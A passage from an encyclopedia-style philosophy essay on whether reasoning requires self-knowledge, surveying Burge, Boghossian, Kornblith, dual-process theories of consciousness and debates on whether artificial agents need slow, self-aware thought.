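Burge also has difficulty explaining why people have a right to trust their judgments about themselves. He calls this right an entitlement, meaning that a person can have it without being able to state or understand its basis. Critical reasoning includes judgments about one's own attitudes. Burge thinks that reflecting on one's attitudes can make one's reasoning more reasonable, which it could not do if those judgments were not reasonable themselves. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement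 to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* reports that Christopher Peacocke asked whether people are entitled to these judgments because of their role in critical reasoning, or whether the judgments can play that role only because people are already entitled to them.

Larkin, in *Burge on our privileged access to the external world*, argues that Burge's account entitles people to too much. Suppose a woman's critical reasoning depends on the judgment that she believes there is a table in front of her. If that judgment has to be true to play its part in the reasoning, her belief about the table is also necessary. By Burge's principle, as Larkin formulates it, she would be entitled to believe the table is there without looking. Burge could restrict the principle to judgments about one's own mind, but he would need a reason to. Both objections concern what entitles a critical reasoner to self-knowledge,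 and neither shows that she can do without it.

### Reasoning that is not critical

Burge's argument applies only to critical reasoning. He thinks human infants and many other animals have thoughts they cannot reflect on, and that some animals probably have reasons for their perceptual beliefs. On his view, having a reason requires neither reflection nor understanding. The woman who found the drawer empty and looked in her coat could therefore have reasoned without reasoning critically.

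Burge does think that all reasoning over time involves the self in a more basic way. A reasoner must retain the earlier steps and their support until she needs them. He argues that memory must mark these steps as her own, because otherwise she would have to establish each one again whenever she used it. Such markers can be very simple. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dog that remembers where its bone is may represent it as its own bone. The dog needs a point of view and a memory to do this, but it does not have to know what it believes.

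Critical reasoning requires more, as Burge argued in 1998. Georg Lichtenberg had objected to Descartes that one can know that thinking is occurring without knowing that anyone is doing it. Burge replied that to understand reasoning fully, one must understand that reasons call for someone to keep or change an attitude, sometimes immediately, and that nobody can understand this without the concept "I". His claim is limited to fully understanding reasoning, which most people who reason have never tried to do.

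### Thoughts whose reference has changed

Burge also holds that what a person is thinking about depends partly on her surroundings. Paul Boghossian used this view to argue that a thinker could know each of her current thoughts and still be unable to check her reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Problem with Critical Reasoning* gives his example of Peter, an opera fan who once saw Pavarotti swim in Lake Taupo. Without noticing, Peter moves to Twin Earth, an imaginary planet just like ours, where he reads interviews with Twin Pavarotti and buys his albums. He then reasons:

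- Pavarotti once swam in Lake Taupo.
- The singer I heard yesterday is Pavarotti.
- So the singer I heard yesterday once swam in Lake Taupo.

The first premise comes from a memory of one man and the second is about another, so the argument is invalid. But Peter cannot discover this by reflection. For each step he can think "I am now thinking that Pavarotti swam in Lake Taupo", or something similar, and thinking it makes it true. He cannot learn from these thoughts that "Pavarotti" refers to different men in the two premises.

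Burge and others deny that Peter refers to different men in the two premises. On this view, Peter's argument is valid but has a false premise, which is the first if both are about Twin Pavarotti and the second if both are about Pavarotti. Others suggest that Peter tacitly assumes there is only one Pavarotti. His mistake would then be factual, and anyone can reason well from a false assumption. This second answer seems to fit everyday cases. Someone who doesn't realise that two colleagues are called Anna may combine what she has heard about each and reach a false conclusion, and we would correct her facts rather than her logic.

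Whichever answer is right, Peter's problem shows that knowing one's current thoughts is not always enough to tell whether one's reasoning is valid. This does not show that critical reasoning is possible without self-knowledge.

### Is inference itself self-conscious?

Some philosophers in the Kantian tradition make a much stronger claim than Burge's. They think that drawing a conclusion involves self-consciousness even before the thinker reviews it. Sebastian Rödl, for example, holds that to judge that something is so is already to be conscious of judging it.

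Marcus, in *The Space of Reasons as Self-Consciousness*, argues that critical reasoning requires self-consciousness, starting from the fact that people do not always put their beliefs together. In his example, Bob is making a frittata for a potluck that evening when his boss calls and tells him to fly to Duluth right away. Bob could know about both the potluck and the flight and still carry on cooking until he connects the two. To draw a conclusion from several premises, one has to think them together, and Marcus proposes that to think them together is to attribute them to the same self.

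Marcus adds that a conclusion can be impossible to resist. For example, a father finds money missing from his wallet and realises that his son must be stealing again. He would like to believe otherwise, but he can't, given his other beliefs. Marcus cites Christine Korsgaard's remark that reasons do not necessarily move us, but that when they do, it may be with the force of necessity. He thinks such necessity holds only among one person's beliefs, and that an account of inference has to explain it.

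Marcus uses a story by Lewis Carroll to rule out some explanations of how people draw conclusions from premises. A tortoise accepts some premises, and accepts that they imply a conclusion, but refuses to draw it. Achilles keeps adding premises to the list, and none of them helps. Marcus argues that it would not help either to give the tortoise a mechanism that produced belief in the conclusion once the list reached a certain length, because the belief would then be something that happened to the tortoise. He thinks that when someone has the premises and their implication clearly in mind together, she believes the conclusion in believing the premises, and no further act is necessary.

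According to Marcus, Burge instead explains the unity of a mind by how we are disposed to respond to beliefs. My beliefs belong together because I am disposed to respond to them with an immediacy that I lack towards yours. Something can mask this disposition, as when Bob goes on cooking. Marcus thinks this explanation is backwards, and that people have the disposition because they are conscious of the beliefs as their own.

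Bob's case shows that a thinker must bring her premises together, but it is less clear that she must think of them as hers. When Bob stops cooking and thinks "The potluck is tonight and the flight leaves now", he is thinking about a potluck and a flight. Marcus would ask what makes this one thought rather than two, but the same question arises for his own answer. The thoughts "I believe the potluck is tonight" and "I believe the flight leaves now" could also occur separately, so something would have to bring them together. To avoid a regress, Marcus must hold that being conscious of a belief as one's own is not a further thought about it.

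Marcus also limits his claim to creatures who see what must be true given what they already believe. He says he is not writing about the kind of cleverness that makes border collies better than basset hounds at getting out of trouble. A clever dog or a machine that solved problems well would therefore not refute him, even if it lacked self-consciousness. But this limit also means that his claim does not cover all of higher cognition.

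### Boyle's implicit self-awareness

Matthew Boyle, who called Byrne's account of self-knowledge mad, has tried to explain how a belief could involve awareness of itself without a second belief about it. In *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*, Roessler introduces Boyle's view with an expert on international affairs who says she believes there will soon be a third world war. Asked how she knows that she believes this, she replies that she judges there will be a war, and that her judgments are usually good evidence of her beliefs. She is treating her own belief as a fact she has discovered about somebody. Boyle says that, given such an answer, he would "demand to speak to the believer herself" and not to her biographer.

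Boyle thinks that in the basic case, believing something and knowing that one believes it are two aspects of one state. On his view, human beliefs are answers to questions that the believer can consider. When someone judges that there will be a war, she treats the question of whether there will be one as closed, and in doing so she is implicitly aware of her belief. She does not need the concept of belief for this, and if she later reflects, she makes this awareness explicit.

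Roessler is sympathetic, but he asks whether implicit awareness is knowledge. If the expert already knows *that* she believes there will be a war, she must have the concept of belief, because nobody can know a fact without the concepts it involves. If her awareness falls short of such knowledge, it seems to be a basis for learning what she believes. She could then say how she knows, and Boyle's view would become one of the accounts it was meant to replace.

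One possible reply is that she grasps the concept of belief implicitly. Michael Dummett suggested that a speaker who always uses "I" and "me" correctly may have an implicit grasp of the nominative and the accusative, even if nobody has taught her grammar. Roessler thinks this is the most promising reply, but doubts that Boyle would accept it, because Boyle holds that people form the concept of belief on the basis of their implicit awareness.

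Roessler prefers a more modest view. Someone absorbed in counting his cigarettes may not be thinking about himself at all, but if asked what he is doing, he can say so immediately, without having to find out. Roessler suggests that being implicitly aware of what one is doing or what one believes is simply having this ability. He thinks anyone who has fully mastered judgment will have it, because making a judgment exposes one to questions such as "How do you know?"

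The two versions support different conclusions. In Boyle's version, self-awareness is present in every human judgment, but a person could have it without being able to think that she believes anything. In Roessler's, real self-knowledge accompanies judgment, but only as an ability to reflect. Neither version implies that a reasoner must reflect each time she draws a conclusion.

### Kornblith's case against reflection

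Hilary Kornblith argued in *On Reflection* (2012) that philosophers expect too much of reflection. When the juror reviews her belief, she uses the same memory and judgment that led her to form it, so she may go wrong again. If a belief needs checking because unchecked beliefs can be wrong, the result of the check needs checking too, and so on without end. Melis and Blakey mention similar regress arguments by Boghossian and Crispin Wright, and conclude that people must sometimes form beliefs rationally without reflective access to their evidence.

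The regress is a good objection to the view that a person must review every belief she holds rationally, but it does not apply to Burge, who says only that critical reasoners can review their beliefs and sometimes do. Kornblith's point about fallibility counts against one reason for valuing reflection, since a second look is not automatically more reliable than the first. But checking can help when the second look uses different evidence, as when the juror visits the scene and finds that a wall blocked the witness's view.

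Kornblith also offers examples of reasoning without reflection, which Boghossian discusses in *Reasoning and Reflection* (2016). Ben is driving home and plans to turn left on Main Street, but he sees that construction is blocking it and stops believing that the turn will get him home. Kornblith asks whether this change is rational only if Ben first thinks about what he believes and his desire to be consistent. His other example is the piping plover, a bird that pretends to have a broken wing to lure intruders away from its nest. If the same person walks past every day without disturbing the nest, the plover stops performing for her but starts again when a stranger uses the path. Kornblith counts this as reasoning because the plover combines new information with old.

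Boghossian replies that combining information is not enough for inference. A habitually depressed man may find that thinking "I am having so much fun" regularly leads him to think "But there is so much suffering in the world". The first thought causes the second because of what it is about, yet the man has not inferred one from the other. According to Boghossian, this is because the man does not take the first to support the second. Boghossian proposes that a transition between thoughts counts as inference only if the thinker takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws it for that reason. He thinks the plover may only be following a built-in rule slightly more complicated than a frog's rule for catching flies.

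Boghossian says that Ben may take the construction to support his conclusion without consciously thinking so. People who have learned to operate a lift soon press the buttons while thinking about other things, but the rules they learned still guide them. Boghossian suggests that rules of reasoning may guide people in the same way, even if they were never conscious of those rules. On this view, fully explicit reasoning is an ideal that ordinary reasoning approximates.

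The depressed man is a convincing example of someone who is not making an inference. But he lacks a grasp of how one claim supports another, which is different from knowing his own beliefs. When Ben takes the construction to show that the turn won't get him home, he can be thinking only about the road. Melis argues in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology* that a thinker can take premises to support a conclusion unreflectively. If so, Boghossian may be right about inference even though Ben did not need to know what he believed.

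### Ordinary people and first-order reasons

Quassim Cassam objects in *Self-Knowledge for Humans* (2014) that philosophers describe an ideally rational being rather than actual people. Like Gertler's first juror, real people often keep beliefs after the evidence for them has collapsed, and experiments suggest that they often misreport their reasons. Burge can accept this because he does not say that people always reason critically. But the more often people reason adequately while being wrong about why they believe what they do, the less of ordinary reasoning his argument explains.

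Blackwood (2020), in *Expressivism, self-knowledge, and rational agency*, rejects the view that a second level of thought monitors and regulates the first. He attributes versions of this view to Shoemaker, Burge and Richard Moran. Following Wittgenstein, he holds that someone who sincerely says "I believe it will rain" is expressing her belief that it will rain, not reporting a discovery about herself. This would explain why she needs no evidence for what she says and why others rarely correct her. Drawing on Davidson and Moran, he then sketches an account of rational agency that uses only first-order thoughts.

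Moran, like Byrne, holds that people normally answer "Do I believe this?" by considering whether it is true. A juror who wonders whether she still believes the defendant is guilty thinks about the witness and the fingerprints, and much of her critical reasoning could be about the same things. If she thinks, "He could not have seen the street from there, so his story is no evidence," she evaluates a reason without mentioning any of her own beliefs.

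This may not always be enough. If the juror has forgotten the witness but still feels certain, she has no testimony to assess. To ask why she is so certain, she has to think about her own certainty. Evaluating reasons seems to require self-knowledge when the thinker needs to find out what her belief rests on, or whether a mood or prejudice has influenced it, but it may not when the relevant reasons are already in front of her.

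### Reasoning with other people

In *Self-Knowledge and Interpersonal Reasoning*, Winokur (2022) argues that self-knowledge makes people more efficient and reliable at reasoning with one another, but he does not claim that all reasoners need it. He means self-knowledge that is more secure than our knowledge of other people and that comes from a source available only to oneself.

Shoemaker argued that people who cooperate need to tell one another what they believe and want, and that if they had to work this out from their own behaviour, others might as well do it for them. Charles Siewert replied that creatures could cooperate simply by showing their attitudes in what they did. But he thought they would still need to represent their own beliefs and desires to justify their actions. If a woman does not know why she acted, the reasons she gives may not match what she does next, and people may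 stop trusting her.

This argument covers only conversations about the speakers themselves. People also argue about topics such as climate change, where they can point to melting ice without mentioning themselves. Annalisa Coliva imagines someone who makes claims, gives evidence for them and withdraws them when necessary, but who cannot answer the question "Do you believe that?" because she lacks the concept of belief. Winokur grants that such a person could reason with others. If he is right, someone can answer "How do you know?" without being able to ascribe beliefs to herself, which counts against Roessler's suggestion that mastering judgment brings the ability to reflect.

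Winokur's claim is about people who do think about their own beliefs. In one example, Maya wants to convince Roman that climate change threatens human civilisation. She has a reason to start the conversation because she thinks they disagree. If she were no better placed than Roman to know what she believes, she might argue for a view she did not hold, or leave it to him to discover where they differed. Her reasoning with him would be less efficient, and she might do better not to attempt it.

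In terms of the five positions, this makes secure self-knowledge useful but dispensable. Someone who doubts, as Cassam does, that people have such knowledge could still accept Winokur's argument and conclude that people reason together less well than they might.

### Autonomy and moral standing

Many philosophers connect autonomy with rational reflection, so the dispute affects which beings people should count as autonomous. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, describes Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot and who decides what to do by rational reflection. Her judgments about what is good and what she ought to do are reasonably accurate and coherent, she knows enough about the world, and nobody has manipulated her into having her values. Mogensen argues that this is enough for autonomy, even without emotions, moods or sensations like pain.

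Mogensen also argues that without such feelings nothing could be good or bad for Artemis, because what is good for someone must move her emotionally. He imagines Stan, a lawyer who sincerely believes that he would be better off in a small town but is glum whenever he visits one. Mogensen thinks Stan is mistaken about what is good for him. Artemis has no feelings about anything, so on this view she has no welfare. Yet people have a duty to respect rational agents' authority over their own lives, even when those agents choose badly. Mogensen argues that we could owe Artemis this respect even though we could not benefit or harm her.

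Whether Artemis must know her own mind depends on what rational reflection involves. On one account, she forms desires about her desires, embracing some and rejecting others, which requires her to represent those desires. But Mogensen notes that an autonomous agent can also evaluate courses of action she does not yet desire, and she might do this by thinking only about the options. If Blackwood is right that rational agency needs no second level of thought, a being that never thought about its own attitudes might deserve the same respect. Mogensen does not have to settle this, because he offers his conditions as sufficient for autonomy, not necessary.

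In *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, Rousse (2026) distinguishes having experiences from reflective self-consciousness, the capacity to make up one's own mind and answer for the result. In his view, the possibility that artificial systems have experiences would give developers reasons for caution, but the stronger demands that go with moral agency depend on reflective self-consciousness. A cat that hears a tin opener expects food, but it cannot ask whether the sound is good evidence that food is coming. People do not hold the cat responsible for its expectation as they would a person for a claim.

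For Rousse, this responsibility requires a subject to be able to follow the norms of a practice, commit itself to claims about how things are, and keep those commitments over time. It must also be able to notice when they conflict with one another or with new evidence, revise them when they prove mistaken, and explain all this to others. He grants that language models adjust their output to a conversation with remarkable sophistication, but he cares whether a system revises an earlier claim because it was mistaken or merely changes state in response to new input.

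Most of these capacities do not obviously require introspection. A system could keep a list of its claims, compare them with the evidence and strike out the ones that failed, much as Fricke's scientists rely on their notebooks. Explaining one's commitments to others is different, because it means answering questions about what one has claimed and why one still accepts it. A being that revised its beliefs well without being able to tell what they were might reason as well as we do, but we would have no way of asking it to defend or withdraw them.

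## Consciousness as a slow, discursive system

An experienced driver on her usual route steers, brakes and changes gear while thinking about something else. When she finds the road closed, she starts to think step by step, often in words. She might reason that the bridge floods in winter, so she had better go round by the station. Many psychologists and philosophers think the whole mind is divided in this way. In their view, conscious thought is a slow, discursive system, meaning that it takes effort and proceeds one step at a time in a language-like form. Unconscious practical processing selects and guides most actions without the agent being aware of it or able to report it.

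If this view is right, people may do much of their reasoning without knowing it. The slow system may also exist only because human brains have limits, in which case a mind without those limits might not need it. But slowness, consciousness and self-awareness are different properties, and the theories disagree about how they are connected.

### Frankish's virtual mind

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people immediately think of ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is five cents. Dual-process theories explain such mistakes by distinguishing two types of thinking. Type 1 is fast, automatic and mostly unconscious. Type 2 is slow, controlled and conscious, and it depends on working memory, the small store that holds what a person currently has in mind. Frankish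 (2021) reports in *Technology & the Human Minds* that people under time pressure give more intuitive answers, and that people with higher general intelligence tend to give more correct ones.

Frankish objects that dual-process theorists list the components of type 2 thinking, such as working memory and executive control, without explaining what does the reasoning. He also doubts that a general-purpose reasoning system would have evolved, since our ancestors faced much more specific problems.

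Frankish's solution is that type 2 thinking is something people do. When a girl does long division on paper, she writes down a numeral and looks at it, and the answer to the next small sum comes to her automatically. She cannot say how she got it, but she writes it down, and the new numeral prompts the next sum. The procedure consists of intentional actions that give her automatic processes new input. Frankish calls this autostimulation, a term he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

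Inner speech works the same way. When the driver silently asks herself "What about the bridge?", she rehearses saying the words, which produces a sensory representation of hearing them. Attention keeps this representation in working memory and makes it available to all her automatic subsystems, which process it much as they would a passenger's question. Their responses compete, and the winning response may be another silent sentence, "It floods in winter", which starts the next cycle.

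On this view, slow thought is serial because a person can perform only one such action at a time, effortful because it takes controlled attention, and conscious because the inner sentence is available throughout the mind. It also holds that no part of the brain exists solely for type 2 thinking. Frankish compares the reflective mind to an operating system, a virtual machine that runs on the brain's hardware, and thinks people acquire it from their culture. People first questioned and advised one another, then talked to themselves aloud, and finally learned to do so silently. Children go through a similar sequence.

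Frankish argues that talking to herself can help the driver even though she already knew that the bridge floods. On this account, a question makes many memories compete to answer it, and the winners influence which memories come up next. This lets her connect knowledge that her automatic processes would not have brought together. Language is especially good for this because most mental subsystems have access to it.

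Little of this requires self-knowledge. One of Frankish's examples is a person wiring a plug who tells himself that one pin is the earth, so the other must be the live. He is thinking about the plug rather than about himself. His inner speech is intentional, but Frankish holds that people often act intentionally without consciously considering their reasons. He may need some sense of which mental tricks are likely to help, but this can be a hunch based on experience.

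Inner speech may instead make self-knowledge possible. *Bermúdez's view on inner speech* (Bernués and Jorba, 2025) critically assesses the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez's claim that nobody can think about a thought without inner speech to hold it in mind. Once the driver has told herself that the bridge floods, she can ask whether she has any good reason to think so. If Bermúdez is right, people need inner speech to know their own thoughts, but they could still use it to reason about bridges and plugs without such knowledge. Self-knowledge and this kind of reasoning would then occur together in humans because both use language.

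### Shea and Frith's three types of cognition

Research on consciousness seems to give conflicting results. Skilled athletes often perform worse when they attend to their movements, yet people solve the bat-and-ball problem by thinking about it consciously. In *Dual-process theories and consciousness*, Shea and Frith (2016) resolve the conflict by separating two distinctions. The first is between conscious representations, which a person experiences, can report and can use in reasoning, and representations that are not conscious. The second is between deliberate and automatic processes. A demanding second task, such as remembering a list of digits, disrupts deliberate processes much more than automatic ones.

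| | Automatic process | Deliberate process |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Representations not conscious** | Type 0: correcting a reach in mid-movement | Possibly nothing |
| **Representations conscious** | Type 1: answering "ten cents" | Type 2: working out that it is five cents |

Type 0 is their addition to the usual theory. If a target moves while someone is reaching for it, the hand changes course so quickly that the person can hardly have become conscious of the movement. These corrections can be close to the mathematical optimum, and they can be right even when conscious judgment is wrong. People who look into a hollow mask see a face that bulges outwards, and they misjudge the position of small targets on it. But when they reach for a target quickly, their hand goes to the right place.

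However, Type 0 cognition uses only a narrow range of information. In one of the reaching experiments, people's hands responded quickly to a change in the target's location but not to a change in its colour. Type 0 cognition also depends on a long history of feedback, whereas Type 2 cognition needs little experience of a problem but much more computation when the problem arises.

Shea and Frith suggest that consciousness helps people combine information from areas they have not previously connected. But the more information might be relevant, the harder it is to calculate the best response. Type 1 cognition uses shortcuts, which sometimes give wrong answers, such as "ten cents" in the bat-and-ball problem. Type 2 cognition can correct these answers by taking more time.

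Shea and Frith do not conclude that any task requires consciousness. Researchers have proposed many functions that only conscious representations could perform, but for almost all of them, others have found plausible evidence of the same effect without consciousness. Shea and Frith compare consciousness to arranging a bookshelf by subject and author, which makes a book much easier to find but is not necessary for finding it.

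Deliberate reasoning may be an exception. Shea and Frith find few reports of people reasoning deliberately with unconscious representations, so one box in the table may be empty. Such reasoning may be possible but difficult. Or deliberate reasoning may consist of automatic steps, each ending in a conscious representation that starts the next. This second explanation would fit Frankish's account of inner speech, and it would make consciousness part of what deliberate reasoning is. Even then, the driver would need to be conscious of the bridge and its flooding, but she would not need to be aware that she believes it floods.

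### Global availability and self-monitoring

In *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?*, Dehaene, Lau and Kouider (2017) distinguish these two kinds of consciousness explicitly. They begin with the fuel light in a car. When it comes on, nothing else in the car changes, so the engine burns fuel as before and the car passes petrol stations even if its navigation system has them on the map. They call isolated processing like this C0, and they think it accounts for most human intelligence. People can unconsciously recognise a face from a new angle, extract the meaning of a word and accumulate evidence for a decision.

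If the fuel signal reached every other system in the car, the navigation system could look for a petrol station and the engine could save fuel. Dehaene and colleagues call this global availability, or C1. A person is conscious of something in this sense when she can remember it, talk about it and act on it. Dehaene and colleagues argue that animals need C1 because their brains contain many specialised processors but their bodies can follow only one course of action at a time. Thirsty elephants, for instance, walk straight to the nearest water hole from 5 to 50 kilometres away. To do this they have to combine what they perceive with what they remember, choose a destination and keep to it.

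Dehaene and colleagues think the brain does this through a global workspace, a network that selects one item at a time and shares it with the specialised processors. This creates a bottleneck, since consciously perceiving one thing can delay or prevent the perception of another.

C2 is self-monitoring. A car with C2 would keep a list of its own subprograms, estimate how likely each was to succeed and revise the estimate when a part failed. In people, C2 includes knowing the position of one's body, sensing that one has made a mistake and sensing how sure one is of an answer. Much of this is the signal-based monitoring that Proust describes.

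Dehaene and colleagues argue that C1 and C2 can each occur without the other. Typists slow down after hitting a wrong key even when they do not consciously notice the mistake, which is C2 without C1. A memory can also come to mind without any accurate sense of how reliable it is, which is C1 without C2. But the two work better together. Two people who tell each other how confident they are make better decisions than either would alone, and a child who knows whether she is better at counting or at remembering sums can choose the method that suits her.

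These examples suggest that self-monitoring is useful but not essential, though they are limited evidence because the typist and the person with the false memory both have C1 and C2 the rest of the time. A particular memory can become globally available without good monitoring, but a mind with no monitoring at all might still be unable to run a workspace well.

### Is self-monitoring part of the slow system?

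On Frankish's account, thinking is slow and reflective because the thinker deliberately stimulates herself. She may use this ability to examine her own beliefs, but she does not have to. Dehaene and colleagues treat self-monitoring as a separate dimension that may or may not accompany globally available thoughts.

Shea and Frith distinguish two kinds of self-monitoring. Researchers can find confidence signals in the brain that predict accuracy very well, and these can feed directly into automatic processing. The confidence people report predicts accuracy less well, because they infer it from conscious cues, such as how easily an answer came to mind. In one study, unconscious information improved people's performance but did not help their confidence ratings distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Shea and Frith conclude that explicit reports of confidence depend on type 2 cognition, the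 slow system, although a more accurate kind of self-monitoring may operate outside it.

Higher-order theories connect consciousness and self-awareness more closely. They hold, roughly, that a mental state is conscious only if the mind represents that state in the right way. On these theories, nobody could think consciously without some awareness of her own mind. *AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) describes Hakwan Lau, one of the three researchers who proposed the division into C1 and C2, as perhaps the leading scientific defender of higher-order theories.

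Schwitzgebel points out that people also seem to monitor themselves a great deal unconsciously. In a conversation, a speaker keeps track of her own aims and of what the other person knows about them. A student preparing for a test keeps judging what she has learned and what she is likely to forget. Probably not all these judgments make people conscious of the states they concern, so higher-order theorists need to explain which kinds of self-representation do. For the same reason, a person who solves a problem without conscious thought may still have monitored herself while solving it.

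### Rosenthal and Bryson on what consciousness does

Although the philosopher David Rosenthal is a higher-order theorist, he argued in *Consciousness and Its Function* (2008) that being conscious of one's thoughts adds little to what those thoughts can do. A driver might go round by the station because she thinks the bridge floods. On Rosenthal's theory, that thought is conscious if she has a further thought, of a suitable kind, that she is thinking it. But her reason for the detour is the flooding, and her first thought would be about the flooding with or without the second. Rosenthal therefore sees no great benefit to reasoning or planning in people's awareness of their thoughts and desires. If he is right, people's awareness of their own reasoning is nearly incidental to it.

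An experiment that Shea and Frith describe seems to count against Rosenthal. Researchers briefly showed people a word such as "table", then asked them to complete "tab" with a different word. People who had consciously seen "table" could avoid it, but those who had not tended to give it as their answer, so consciousness seems to have made a difference. Rosenthal could reply that a consciously seen word is also more widely available in the brain, and that this availability may explain the result even if thoughts about one's own perception play no part.

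His argument is less convincing when people reason about themselves. A juror who suspects that her certainty comes from prejudice may discount it, which she would not do if she thought only about the defendant.

Bryson (2012), in *A Role for Consciousness in Action Selection*, argues that the function of consciousness is to direct learning. Thinking takes time, and delay can put an animal at a disadvantage. Male mollies, for example, often mate with females of a related species, from which they gain nothing, but a male that stopped to tell the two species apart would lose mates to males that did not. If conscious attention slows animals down, it must have a benefit that makes up for the delay. Bryson suggests that it lets them look for a better way of doing something while they are doing it.

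Bryson's evidence comes from a 1996 study of macaques that had learned to choose between items from an ordered series. Younger monkeys took longer to choose when two items were close together in the order. Old monkeys were quicker on every pair and just as accurate, but when the rewards changed, only the younger ones learned to behave differently. She concludes that the younger monkeys could have chosen without the extra time and used it to look for alternatives, taking longer when they were less certain.

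This may be the right explanation, but age could have affected the monkeys' speed and their learning separately. Bryson also says that nobody has yet shown in the laboratory that such hesitation goes with conscious awareness.

Bryson thinks a machine would need conscious attention only if it had to learn and could not learn fast enough to model its whole environment. Such a machine should attend to what it is currently doing, since it will probably have to do the same again, and attend longer to whatever it fails to predict. So it needs some measure of its own uncertainty, but not a concept of itself. She considers self-awareness neither necessary nor sufficient for consciousness. Google, for example, holds many searchable representations of itself, but she sees no reason to call its search engine conscious.

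### The inference to artificial agents

If slow thought exists to deal with new problems and limited capacity, an agent that had neither might manage without it. We can set out the argument like this:

1. People use slow, self-aware thought to solve problems that are new to them and to make the best use of limited capacity.
2. Unconscious practical processing is enough to act well in areas that an agent has already mastered.
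3. An artificial agent could master every area it deals with and have capacity to spare.
4. So an artificial agent could act well through unconscious practical processing alone.

The philosopher Susan Schneider gave a similar argument in the magazine *Nautilus*. She observed that people need consciousness mainly for new tasks that require attention, and suggested that little would be new to a superintelligence with expert knowledge of every subject. It could rely on unconscious processing, as an experienced driver does on a familiar road. Schneider was asking whether such a system would have experiences, not whether it would know its own beliefs. But if her premises are true, they may also give reason to doubt that it would need to reflect slowly on its own thoughts.

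Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is Most of the Intelligence in the Universe Non-Conscious AI?*, made two objections. One was that a superintelligence would never run out of new problems. Mathematical problems can be arbitrarily difficult. Even a superintelligence that did not care about mathematics would probably care about rivals, and it would gain by being slightly more intelligent than they were. The rivals would gain in the same way, so there is no obvious limit to how hard its problems could become.

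A commenter replied that the first superintelligence would prevent any rivals from arising. Schwitzgebel thought this might be true on Earth but doubted it would be true across the universe. Widely separated parts of one superintelligence could not coordinate, and they might split into competitors.

His other objection was that a large system probably needs either high-level self-representation or broad sharing of information to act coherently over long periods. Otherwise, "its left hand wouldn't know what its right hand is doing." He imagined a large AI that knew it was representing a great deal of light from one direction. It could report this to other AIs and adjust its long-term goals, its hearing and its use of language accordingly. On many theories of consciousness, a representation that was this widely shared or introspectively reportable would be conscious.

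Schneider replied in a guest post on Schwitzgebel's blog in January 2017 that he was assuming an AI would solve new problems the way people do. She said other architectures might solve them without consciousness or a workspace, and an AI might also have no central system. An octopus apparently has more neurons in its arms than in its brain, and its arms can act without the brain. Stock markets are highly coordinated but have no single place where everything comes together.

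She also discussed patients in whom surgeons have cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. She thinks it plausible that such a patient contains two conscious subjects, yet the two sides of the body coordinate so well that even the patient's spouse does not notice. She explains this coordination by saying that each half of the brain monitors what the other half does.

Finally, Schneider argued that an AI with a workspace might still not be conscious, because consciousness may depend on properties of neurons that engineers don't need to copy. In her view, building consciousness into an AI might be expensive and pointless, like building a gold sphere the size of Venus. An advanced civilisation could perhaps build such a sphere, but she doubts that anyone will ever have a reason to.

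In a brief reply in the comments, Schwitzgebel also mentioned theories in which information becomes conscious by being widely broadcast, without a central system. He wrote that most of the leading scientific theories link consciousness to the most obvious ways of coordinating complex action over time. This gives some reason to expect consciousness in a general AI, though he agreed that nobody should be very confident.

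By 2026 he had become more sceptical. The evidence for workspace and higher-order theories comes from humans and other vertebrates, and he does not see how it could establish either theory for every possible mind. He writes that it seems perfectly possible to build an AI with a global workspace and no higher-order representation, or the reverse.

This matters for his objection about coherence, which required either self-representation or broad sharing of information. If an AI can have one without the other, a coherent agent may need only the sharing. The large AI needs information that there is a lot of light in one direction to adjust its goals and its hearing, but it does not obviously need to know that it is representing the light. The two halves of a split brain do need information about each other, but on Schneider's account they get it by observing behaviour, as Shoemaker's self-blind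 George would have to do to learn about himself. This suggests that a system could coordinate its parts without introspection.

### Testing the premises

There is good evidence for part of the first premise. People turn to slow thought when a task is new, and Shea and Frith's account explains why it helps. In *Artificial intelligence, human cognition, and conscious supremacy*, Mogi (2024) goes further and suggests that conscious processing can perform some computations that unconscious processing could do in principle but not in any practical time, such as those needed to deal flexibly with new situations. He proposes to identify these computations by starting with everything people can do and removing whatever AI systems can also do.

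This method will work only if the AI systems are not conscious, which is disputed. It also would not show that a task can be done without slow thought, because a machine may think slowly too. A language model that writes out intermediate steps before answering resembles Frankish's reflective thinker in one respect: each sentence it writes becomes input for the next.

The premise also assumes that slow thought is serial only because human capacity is limited. Dehaene and colleagues give another reason. An agent with many sources of information must still settle on one course of action, and they think any animal or autonomous AI system faces this problem. More memory would not remove it for an agent with one body, although an agent with a thousand bodies could make more of its choices at the same time.

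The second premise holds for many familiar tasks. Go programs have reached superhuman strength by learning from past rewards, a kind of learning that people can do unconsciously. Mogi gives the example of speech, in which the tongue may change shape up to twelve times a second, much too fast for conscious control. But speakers often do think about what to say. The premise is safest for tasks that stay much the same, since a driver who has mastered a route may still be unprepared for some closures.

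The third premise is the weakest. Shea and Frith mention a maze with five choices between left and right, which gives 32 routes. A hundred such choices give about 10<sup>30</sup>. A faster computer can look further ahead, but each additional choice doubles the number of routes, so no computer could check every route through a long enough maze. An agent can learn shortcuts for mazes it has seen, but rivals may change the maze. Schwitzgebel's point about novelty therefore seems right, at least for an agent that has to compete with others as capable as itself.

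Frankish would also reject the third premise, because he thinks automatic processes alone would not bring together everything an agent knows. He suggests that the best way to create general intelligence may be to build artificial creatures with animal-like minds and teach them to stimulate themselves. Their reflective minds might be richer and more complex than ours, since they need not have the same working memory or language as us.

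Even if an agent needs slow thought, it may not need to know its own beliefs. To find its way through a maze, for example, it could search possible routes by representing only the maze and the results of each turn. A measure of how promising the search was would help it decide when to stop. Using that measure would be metacognition, but it would not require the agent to think of itself as having beliefs.

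The argument's conclusion is also compatible with self-monitoring, which can be unconscious. The typist's fingers slow down after a mistake she has not noticed. Similarly, an artificial agent with no slow, conscious thought could track how often it was wrong about each kind of problem and act more cautiously on the kinds it had often got wrong.

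## Experiments and clinical cases in people

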